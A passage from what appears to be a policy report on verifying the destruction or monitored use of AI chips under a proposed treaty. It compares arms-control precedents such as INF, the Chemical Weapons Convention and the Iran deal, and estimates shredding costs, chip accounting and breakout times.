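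The protocol also allowed a few alternatives. The Soviet Union got rid of 72 SS-20s by launching them, under rules that stopped it from using the launches as tests. Each side could put 15 disabled missiles on display. If an accident destroyed a missile, its owner had to report the loss within 48 hours, and the other side could inspect the site.

Before a missile reached the site, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead and the guidance parts. Both governments therefore destroyed the means of delivery but kept their nuclear explosives. This made agreement easier, since neither side had to show the other how its warheads worked.

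By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out the American inspections, counted 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. In the first year, its inspectors made 244 visits and saw 945 Soviet missiles destroyed, according to a chronology carried by the Federation of American Scientists.

### Why the Soviet Union accepted a larger cut

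The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States because both sides agreed to end at zero. President Reagan had proposed this in 1981. Soviet negotiators first asked for a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French weapons counted in the Western total. They walked out in 1983 as American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. Those missiles could reach Soviet territory, whereas the Soviet SS-20 could reach no American state except Alaska. Soviet leaders were probably willing to give up more missiles to remove a more direct threat.

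Equal limits would require far more uneven cuts in chips than in missiles. If the United States and China both went to zero, the five largest American owners alone would destroy about 14 times as much computing power as China. If each country destroyed the same percentage of its chips, the United States would keep its lead, which China would have little reason to accept. The United States would therefore need to believe, as Reagan did about missiles, that removing the other side's hardware was worth destroying more of its own.

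### Factory gates

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile. The two looked alike, according to The Moscow Times (2012), and American inspectors had to make sure nobody was smuggling out an SS-20 inside a slightly larger SS-25. The inspectors lived beside the plant and checked what came out. Under the inspection protocol, available from the Federation of American Scientists, they could weigh and measure vehicles, scan the canisters and look inside up to eight canisters a year. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

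This worked because missiles are big, so inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small or too light to carry one. A silicon wafer, the disc on which factories make chips, has room for about 60 H100 processors, and a standard carrier holds 25 wafers. One person could therefore carry about 1,500 processors out of the factory in a box, though they would be useless until someone added memory and packaged them. Baker would supplement checks at the gate with instruments on the chip-making machines to count their output, which inspectors would compare with the factory's purchases of materials.

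### How the treaty ended

The right to inspect expired in 2001, but the ban on the missiles continued. Russia later developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. According to American intelligence, Russia tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other types of missile, and over short distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied this and said the missile's range was under 500 kilometres.

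The United States accused Russia of a violation about five years after the missile's development began, according to Baker. Five years after that, American officials reportedly said that Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. Baker concludes that the United States probably discovered the violation before it gave Russia a substantial advantage. But the discovery didn't stop the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, citing Russia's violation, and that the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

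The original destruction was still real, because Russia had to design and build a new missile, which could take years to do without being caught. If existing factories kept running, they could replace destroyed chips much faster.

### Chemical weapons and the problem of incomplete lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them. Each country chooses its own method, but it may not bury the weapons, dump them at sea or burn them in open pits, and the destruction must be "essentially irreversible". Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) stayed on site while destruction plants were operating.

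Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared stocks totalling about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, more than ten years after the final deadline of 2012. The convention also covers factories. Scher and colleagues note that members declared 97 production facilities and that inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them.

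Syria shows why verifying the destruction of declared weapons may not be enough. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By January 2016 the OPCW had confirmed that all of the declared chemicals had been destroyed. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. An investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility.

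OPCW staff had been questioning Syria's declaration since 2014. Syria amended it repeatedly, but the organisation never accepted it as accurate and complete. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been connected with chemical weapons, several times the number Syria had declared.

Destroying the declared chemicals was still worthwhile, since Syria could have used them in its civil war. But the small amount left was enough to kill many people. A small remainder of chips would also be a threat if a few thousand could train a dangerous model. A country that destroyed 95 percent of its chips and issued only accurate destruction certificates might still have enough left for several forbidden training runs.

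### A procedure for chips

No government has published a procedure for destroying AI chips in front of a rival. The steps below combine the INF rules with the ordinary practice of companies that destroy computers.

1. **Declaration.** The owner lists the serial number, model, condition and location of each chip. Inspectors from both sides receive the list before anything moves.
2. **Receipt.** Inspectors count the chips at the owner's site and compare them with the list. The owner removes any storage drives, which hold data but can't do AI calculations.
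3. **Identity check.** Inspectors confirm that the chips are genuine, using attestation, timed tests and physical examination.
4. **Sealed transport.** They pack the chips in crates with numbered seals that show any attempt to open them. Both sides photograph the seals, and cameras and satellite trackers record the journey.
5. **Second count.** At the destruction plant, inspectors check the seals, count the chips again and retest a random sample.
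6. **Shredding.** Inspectors first confirm that the shredder is empty. They then watch the chips go in, guard the exits and search the room afterwards, while cameras record the whole process.
7. **Residue check.** They weigh the fragments and sieve them for pieces that are too large. The fragments then go to a metal smelter.
8. **Certificate.** Both sides sign a record for each chip and mark its serial number as destroyed on a shared register.

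Cheating is easiest between the identity check and the shredding. An owner could swap 50 tested H100s for 50 dead H100s, and the shredded residue would be the same. If the chips are tested in the building where they will be shredded, they only have to move a few metres, and inspectors can watch them the whole way. Large owners could host a mobile shredder, while small owners could send their chips to a regional plant for testing and shredding.

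Weighing the residue provides only limited evidence that every chip was destroyed. Suppose each chip weighs 3 kilograms with its board and cooler. A batch of 1,000 would weigh 3,000 kilograms, and losing 1 percent of that as dust would remove 30 kilograms, the weight of ten chips. Inspectors couldn't tell this loss from the theft of ten chips by weight alone, and a thief could also replace the missing weight with scrap.

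Baker's sketch of how chip accounting might work includes a similar stage, called "elimination inspections". A country might report that it had melted chips but keep them, so inspectors would watch an agreed procedure, and surveillance equipment would keep running while the inspectors were away. Baker also suggests that data centres hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them out. Otherwise, an operator asked to show a missing chip could always say that it had just been shipped.

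Melting chips makes them impossible to recover but also removes the evidence. Copper smelters already take scrap electronics, and their silicon ends up in the slag, where no one could count the chips. Inspectors should therefore finish the residue check before the fragments reach the furnace.

### How small must the pieces be?

Official standards for destroying computer equipment aim to protect data. The US National Security Agency requires government users to reduce solid-state drives that held secrets to pieces about 2 millimetres across. The international standard ISO/IEC 21964 sets several maximum fragment sizes for electronic storage, including 160, 30 and 10 square millimetres. Recyclers who only want the metals typically break equipment into pieces a few centimetres across.

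AI chips don't need such fine shredding, since the aim is to stop them from calculating. A cut through a processor severs thousands of microscopic wires that nobody can rejoin. The main danger is that a processor might pass through the machine whole. An H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, and given the limits of the equipment that makes it, its shorter side must be about 25 millimetres. It couldn't pass whole through a screen with 20-millimetre holes, even edge first, but the memory stacks beside it could, because they are only about a centimetre across. A screen with 5-millimetre holes would stop both from passing through whole.

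The table gives rough costs for 10,000 H100s, which weigh 30 tonnes. The shredding speeds and the rate of $60 an hour for each of four observers are assumptions.

| | Coarse shredding (20 mm) | Fine shredding (2 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1,000 kg an hour | 100 kg an hour |
| Time | 30 hours | 300 hours |
| Cost of observers | $7,200 | $72,000 |
| Observers, per chip | $0.72 | $7.20 |

Recyclers generally charge between a few dollars and $20 to shred a hard drive. If shredding a chip cost $20 and the identity checks cost $25, the total would be $46 to $52 per chip, about 0.3 percent of the $17,000 it would cost to replace the computing power. Even at five times that, the total would hardly affect the budget.

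Capacity shouldn't be a problem either. Twenty million chips would weigh 60,000 tonnes, while the world threw away about 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022. At the assumed speed, 75 fine shredders running almost continuously could destroy all the chips in a year. Recruiting enough inspectors whom both sides trust would probably be harder.

### Memory, boards and spare parts

The INF protocol had separate rules for missiles, canisters, launchers and transport vehicles, because a country could have used the surviving equipment with new or hidden missiles. AI hardware also has parts that are useful on their own:

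| Part | Possible use if it survives | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with memory attached | Training and running models | Shred to 5 mm, with a certificate for each |
| Loose memory | Making new AI chips or expanding old ones | Shred, or reuse only with permission |
| Switches that link chips | Rebuilding a fast cluster | Shred with the chips |
| Empty circuit boards | Holding transplanted processors, or making fakes | Cut through the place where the processor sat |
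| Power supplies and ordinary processors | Everyday computing | Inspect and release |

Memory matters most because it is scarce and expensive. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that suppliers had evaded American export controls by shipping this kind of memory to China attached to cheap chips with weak solder, which made it easy to remove. If a buyback let owners keep the memory, some of it could end up in new AI chips made by a factory outside the agreement.

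The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids owners from salvaging or reselling parts from retired chips unless its technical body expressly allows it. This is rightly stricter than the INF Treaty, which let each side keep the warheads from its destroyed missiles. Keeping those warheads made little difference because each superpower already had thousands of others, but salvaged memory could be used to replace what the programme had destroyed. The ban is expensive, since each scrapped B200 contains memory estimated to cost about $3,000 to make. The technical body could reasonably allow reuse in chips that inspectors already monitor.

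### Dead chips and destruction certificates

Under the rule proposed by Scher and colleagues, broken, defective and surplus chips all count as working until the coalition certifies their destruction. Without such a rule, an owner could report a working chip as dead and keep it. If 3 percent of chips failed each year, a country with a million H100s would report 30,000 dead ones annually. If those chips actually worked, they could fill 15 clusters of 2,000.

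A chip lost in a fire would also count as working until inspectors had found its remains. The INF Treaty had looser rules for accidents, but inventing a warehouse fire that destroyed 5,000 chips is much easier than inventing the loss of a missile.

The draft also bars members from destroying chips without oversight. A government that destroyed its chips in private could have no way to prove it, as happened with Iraq's weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons under supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed much of the stock that summer and kept poor records. Inspectors spent years trying to confirm what it had done, and the unanswered questions became part of the American case for invading in 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

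Scher and colleagues leave the contents of the destruction certificate to an unwritten annex. A good starting point would be the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's sample form for destroyed storage devices. It has fields for the maker, model and serial number, the method and equipment used, how the result was checked, and who signed, where and when. A chip certificate should also include the seal numbers, the identity test results and a signature from the other side's inspector.

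The second signature matters because a recycler's word may not be enough. In 2020 Apple sued GEEP, a Canadian company it had hired to dismantle more than 500,000 iPhones, iPads and watches. Apple said at least 100,000 had been resold, and that it noticed because many were still connecting to mobile networks. GEEP blamed three dishonest employees. Diverted AI chips would be harder to notice, since their new owners could keep them off the internet. They would also be worth far more than old phones, so an employee would have more reason to steal them.

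### Would storage work as well?

Baker suggests that governments could require chips to be stored until they are unusable or obsolete, and only then destroyed. The destruction would not need to be watched so closely, because someone who diverted a chip at the shredder would gain little.

Storage alone is unlikely to make chips unusable, because they wear out mainly through heat and use. But they would become obsolete compared with newer hardware. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a chip's share of the total would shrink by a factor of about 46 over four years in storage.

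But a stored chip would remain just as useful for a forbidden training run even as its share of the world's computing power shrank. If software kept improving threefold a year, 10,000 stored H100s could do after four years what 810,000 could have done at the start. If governments also halted chip production, nothing would replace the old chips, and a diverted H100 would become more valuable every year. Storage therefore makes sense for a short time while governments set up destruction plants, but it would make diversion harmless only if dangerous models always needed the newest hardware.

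### Proof of what remains

Perfect supervision of the shredder would prove how many chips a country had destroyed, not how many it had left. To estimate that, inspectors would need a balance:

chips remaining = chips bought or made + chips smuggled in − chips exported − chips certified as destroyed

Suppose sales records show that a country received a million H100s and sent 20,000 abroad, and inspectors have certified the destruction of 930,000. That leaves 50,000 unexplained. Some might have gone to landfill before the agreement, some might be errors in the records, and some might be running in a secret data centre, but these totals can't show which.

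The gap between the estimated and true number of chips could be very large. If the estimate of about a million H100-equivalents for China is as uncertain as Epoch AI's sales figures, the true number could be as high as 1.5 million. China could then destroy a million under perfect supervision and still have 500,000, enough for 250 clusters of 2,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as its authors know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

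Several kinds of evidence could narrow the range:

- **Sales records.** Scher and colleagues would collect several years of records from chipmakers and from companies that build servers, such as Dell and Supermicro. They argue that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors could check a sample rather than see every customer's name.
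- **Manufacturing records.** The number of processors and memory stacks that suppliers delivered sets an upper limit on how many chips a company could have made.
- **Old electricity bills.** Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling. A site that used that much power last year but declares only 5,000 chips has something to explain, and it can't go back and change a power company's records as easily as its own.
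- **Records of smuggling.** Seized shipments and dealers' accounts would help with chips that official sales records assign to the wrong country. Scher and colleagues' estimate of how many H100s smugglers have taken to China spans a factor of ten, so better information here might help more than anything else.

Inspectors can also estimate how many clusters are missing from a country's register by comparing it with a second list. Suppose a country registers 900 clusters, and foreign intelligence separately identifies 200, of which 190 are on the register. The register then seems to cover 95 percent of clusters, so the estimated total is 900 ÷ 0.95, or about 947, and around 47 are unregistered. This method, which biologists also use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a cluster's chance of being on the other. But a government that hides a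 cluster from the register will also try to hide it from foreign intelligence, so the true number missing is likely to be higher.

South Africa is an encouraging precedent for checking a stock after it has been destroyed. It built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. International inspectors then compared the uranium production it reported with its plants' operating records, and interviewed people who had worked there. They found no sign that anything was missing. But South Africa had already decided to give up its bombs, and it let the inspectors go almost anywhere. A country destroying chips only because its rival was doing the same might be much less helpful.

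The earlier this evidence is collected, the better it will be, because resellers close, companies delete old invoices and used chips change hands without paperwork. Scher and colleagues want governments to start gathering intelligence on each other's chips before any agreement takes effect. Governments could also require chipmakers, server makers and large dealers to keep their sales records for at least ten years. This would cost very little, and governments could do it without waiting for a treaty.

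## Could chips be kept in monitored data centres instead of being destroyed?

Destroying a chip prevents useful work as well as misuse. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave nearly all AI chips running and have inspectors monitor them. This would be safe only if the inspectors knew what the chips were doing and other countries had time to react if a government expelled the inspectors.

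### The consolidation plan

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. By the same deadline it would submit a register listing each cluster's location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and the links between them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days.

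Owners would keep legal title to their chips and have remote access to them. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay in place if their owners installed security and monitoring equipment, while clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move into larger facilities. The draft gives no general rule for clusters between those sizes.

Moving small clusters to larger data centres would make monitoring affordable. If an inspector costs $250,000 a year, four inspectors at a site with 100 H100s would cost $10,000 per chip each year, while forty at a site with 100,000 chips would cost $100 per chip.

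An appendix sets staged targets, starting with the largest clusters. The last column shows how long a cluster of exactly the stated size would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the treaty bans training.

| Clusters above | Under monitoring by | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
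| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The smallest clusters in each group would come under monitoring at about the time they could finish a forbidden run, but larger ones could finish well before then. A cluster of 9,000 H100s could complete a run in 1.3 days but stay unmonitored until day 10. A cluster of 90 H100s could complete five runs before the end of year 2.

The last target also comes about 20 months after the treaty's 120-day deadline. Scher and colleagues expect owners to report every covered cluster by day 100, which would leave the remaining time for finding owners who hadn't. But the treaty obliges countries to find and move the clusters, not just collect reports. An honest government could easily miss the deadline, and its rivals would struggle to tell slowness from cheating. A longer legal deadline for clusters below 100 would avoid this.

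The first target looks achievable. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a program for spotting data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, with cooling units like those on many shops and offices. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Destroying every declared chip wouldn't solve that problem either.

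### What inspectors would have to prove

Inspectors would have to prove that the chips at each declared site were still there and were either switched off or doing permitted work. Checking that the chips are there is fairly easy, because inspectors can count them, seal racks and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

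It is also easy to confirm that a site has no power. The draft therefore requires owners to switch chips off whenever the treaty's technical body can't verify how they are being used.

Chips that are working are much harder to check, because a forbidden run needs so little of a large site's time:

- One H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁴ operations take about 281,000 H100-hours.
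- A site with 1,000 H100s has 8.8 million H100-hours a year, and a forbidden run would use 3.2 percent of them.
- A site with 100,000 has 876 million, and the same run would use 0.03 percent.

If inspectors could account for 99.9 percent of the computing at the larger site, the rest would still be enough for three forbidden runs.

Inspectors may also need to check what finished models are doing, since the treaty bans some AI research as well as large training runs. A site that trains nothing could still use its models for banned research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through their ordinary work, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption becomes less safe with each new generation of models.

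### Which methods are ready?

In the August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called monitoring of working chips "early stage research" and said "we're not totally sure what to do".

| Method | What it could show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | Chips are present or switched off | Ready, and in use at nuclear sites |
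| Power meters and software that classifies jobs | Chips are training models | Works with cooperative owners, unproven against cheats |
| Repeating part of the declared work | The owner's records are true | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Recording all network traffic | No undeclared results left by cable | A published design |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups can't easily join in one large run | Probably possible with small changes to existing equipment |
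| Meters inside chips | How much each chip has computed | Needs years of development |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated how close 20 hardware controls are to use. Software that monitors power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But Ansari found no systematic test in which owners disguised their training as other work, and no published false alarm rate for power readings.

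Inspectors could also require owners to declare every job, then rerun a random part of the work on computers elsewhere and compare the results. Those computers would handle commercial and state secrets, so both countries would have to trust them. Repeating an AI calculation doesn't always give exactly the same result, and a cheat could hide data in the small differences.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check the declarations. A device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would compute cryptographic hashes of the traffic, and the owner would store the traffic itself. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and have the owner send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If each record covered the same amount of computing, inspectors would need about 9,400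 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a single forbidden run in a year's records from a site with 100,000 H100s, by the same calculation as for fake chips.

That is a manageable number, but the device would only make it hard to send the results of forbidden computing out by cable. It wouldn't stop the computing itself, and guards would still have to stop people from leaving with the results. In June 2026 the device was still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expected that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration model.

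Slow links are more promising in the short term. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the corrections that chips exchange during a large training run.

The limit would have to be very tight. If such a group produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, sending the text takes 3.2 megabits a second. In the Covenant run, each group could upload at 110 megabits a second and spent about 70 seconds exchanging its changes after every 20 minutes of training. At 3.2 megabits a second, sending the same changes would take about 40 minutes, so the chips would be idle two-thirds of the time.

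But chat services often add about 200 bytes of formatting to every token, according to Cankaya and colleagues. The same group would then need 160 megabits a second, more than a Covenant group had for uploads. Owners would have to remove the formatting before inspectors could set a useful bandwidth limit. Even with that limit, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations by themselves in 91 days, so inspectors would still need to check what each group was doing.

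Meters inside the chips are furthest from use. H100s already count their own operations, but these counters are meant for finding faults, and Ansari thinks they would be weak protection against a determined cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, and think engineers could add meters to existing chips within one or two years of development if governments already knew where the chips were.

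A treaty signed now would therefore depend mostly on human inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that access can often replace missing technology, since inspectors who can enter a site and see its programs need fewer sophisticated devices. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will resist such access. The draft would let sensitive sites have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of those sites.

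### How quickly could a country break out?

If a government expelled the inspectors, other countries would notice immediately. The time they had to respond would depend on how many chips the government held and how much computing a dangerous model needed. For C operations on N H100s, the time in seconds is:

T = C ÷ (N × 9.9 × 10¹⁴)

| H100-equivalents seized | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
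|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 12 days |

These times assume that the government has its data and software ready and can make all the chips work together efficiently. It would probably need longer, especially if the chips were at several sites.

Training a model with 10²⁴ operations would break the treaty but probably wouldn't produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues chose the limit because it was below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 methods. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations. Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and better software keeps lowering the amount. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little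 over six years.

The treaty's procedure for settling disputes is too slow for a large site. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation isn't good enough, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In those six days, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete about fifty runs of 10²⁴ operations, while a site with 1,000 could complete about half of one.

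The Executive Council would start with only two members, the United States and China. Both would have to approve each inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still impose sanctions, sabotage the site or, as a last resort, bomb it. The draft lets countries skip the milder steps in an emergency, but their leaders would still have to decide within hours whether to attack a nuclear power.

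Koopmanschap and Barten expect complete shutdown to work even if other controls fail, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one place. This is less reassuring if a government breaks the rules than if a company does, since a government could take over the site and its power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how countries would respond after detecting a violation.

### Iran's stored centrifuges

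Sealed storage would delay a breakout because the owner would have to reinstall the chips first. Iran put centrifuges into monitored storage under the 2015 nuclear deal and later reinstalled some of them.

In 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Under a deal with six world powers, it kept about 6,100 in place and could use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It removed the other 13,000 or so and stored them at Natanz, its main enrichment site, under IAEA monitoring. It could take the stored centrifuges out only to replace broken ones.

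Other parts of the deal were harder to reverse. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. It also removed the core vessel of its unfinished Arak reactor and filled the vessel with concrete. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran started exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019 and that November resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site where the deal had left 1,044 centrifuges in place. It also reinstalled two groups of 164 advanced centrifuges that it had taken down under the deal. By 2021 it had about a thousand centrifuges of one advanced model in the main plant at Natanz, roughly the number it had removed. In early 2023 a senior American defence official said Iran could produce enough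 material for a bomb in about 12 days.

The monitoring let inspectors report which machines Iran was reinstalling, but it didn't stop Iran from using them. It also weakened as the danger grew, with Iran withholding camera recordings from February 2021 and removing many of the cameras in 2022. The stored machines were only part of the problem, because Iran was also building new centrifuges that were faster than most of the old ones.

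The reactor vessel never went back into use. But in 2019 the head of Iran's nuclear agency said the country had secretly bought spare tubes like those it had filled with concrete. Destroying declared equipment is less effective if the owner has spares.

Scher and colleagues note that Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, almost six years after Iran's first breaches. Other countries would have much less time to respond if a government put stored chips back into use. xAI says that its first large data centre in Memphis began training 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. A government with 100,000 H100s in sealed storage and a suitable building nearby might therefore need only a few weeks to start training. Removing the building's power and cooling equipment would add months.

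### What if a country withdraws?

The United States left the Iran deal by announcement and gave up no equipment. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would be much harder to leave. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either place its covered clusters and advanced chip-making machines under control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently unusable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still attack its facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties.

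A government planning a breakout would ignore the rule, much as North Korea put up with sanctions after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a country that gave notice and kept its chips running would clearly be in breach, and others would have up to a year to prepare.

The rule works less well for an honest country that wants to leave because its rival is cheating. That country would have to give up its chips first, and the rival would have a vote on where they went. An American or Chinese government would be unlikely to obey the rule in that situation.

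Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could be designed to stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Countries could also put their most important data centres in a third country, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

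### Choosing between the options

This table compares the options for a site with 100,000 H100s. The fourth column shows how long a government that broke the agreement would need to reach 10²⁴ operations.

| Option | Value kept | Can the owner's government reverse it? | Breakout time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | Nearly all | Yes, by expelling inspectors | About 3 hours | About $10 million a year for forty inspectors |
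| Sealed storage | Resale value, which may fall by a third a year | Yes, by breaking the seals | Weeks | Lost use, worth about $2 billion a year in rent |
| Use in a third country | Most of it | Only by recovering the chips | Probably months | Moving the chips and relying on the host |
| Remote disabling | Nearly all, until someone uses the switch | Yes, if it can bypass the switch | Hours if the switch fails | Years of development |
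| Destruction | None | No | Until it gets new chips | $1.7 billion to replace the computing power |

Sealed storage looks like the worst of these options for periods longer than a few months. Owners lose the use of their chips, yet the government can have them running again within weeks. As with the American-funded plutonium store at Mayak, there is also no guarantee that the owner will use the store as planned.

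Keeping the chips in a third country would offer a better balance, since owners could still use them remotely. But few countries have enough spare electricity for millions of chips, and the host would have to be willing to resist a superpower. Remote disabling would be ideal if it worked, but existing chips have no off switch that is secure against a government. Even a secure switch could be dangerous, because a rival or a hacker might use it during an unrelated crisis.

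The great advantage of destruction is that it doesn't depend on unfinished technology or on a government remaining cooperative. Inspectors can watch a shredder today, but they don't yet have a way to account for as much as 99.97 percent of the work done at a large site. If the chip factories are gone too, destruction also makes a breakout visible and could delay it by a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues' estimate.

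Keeping the chips has two main advantages. People could go on using existing AI for medicine, science and ordinary work, and governments would have a reason to join the treaty, since members could use and buy chips that outsiders couldn't. A treaty that few countries joined would leave many chips outside it. Scher and colleagues therefore don't think a longer breakout time is clearly worth the loss of every AI chip. A decision to keep the chips is also easier to correct than a decision to destroy them. Bringing chips together makes them easier to destroy later, according to the notes to a related treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence.

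Destroying only some of the chips may seem a sensible compromise, but it gains little time until most of them have gone. Take a country with a million H100s, 50,000 of them hidden:

| Declared chips destroyed | Chips left, including hidden ones | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 12 days |
| Half | 525,000 | 22 days |
| 90 percent | 145,000 | 81 days |
| All | 50,000 | 234 days |

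Destroying the first half of the declared chips gains ten days, while destroying the last tenth gains five months. After that, the hidden chips limit how much time can be gained, so better searches for them would gain more time than better methods of destruction.

Governments could instead start from how long they need to respond. If a dangerous model needs C operations and other countries need R days to stop a breakout, the most H100s a country can safely keep within reach is:

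N = C ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁹ × R)

With 10²⁷ operations and 30 days, the limit is about 390,000 chips, including hidden ones. That is well below the million or so that Chinese companies own, and a tiny fraction of what American companies own. If software kept improving threefold a year, the limit would fall to 130,000 after one year and 43,000 after two. On these assumptions, monitored use at home could be safe for only a small part of today's stock. The rest would have to go to a trusted third country or be destroyed, unless governments agreed on a much faster response or engineers built a switch that a government couldn't bypass.
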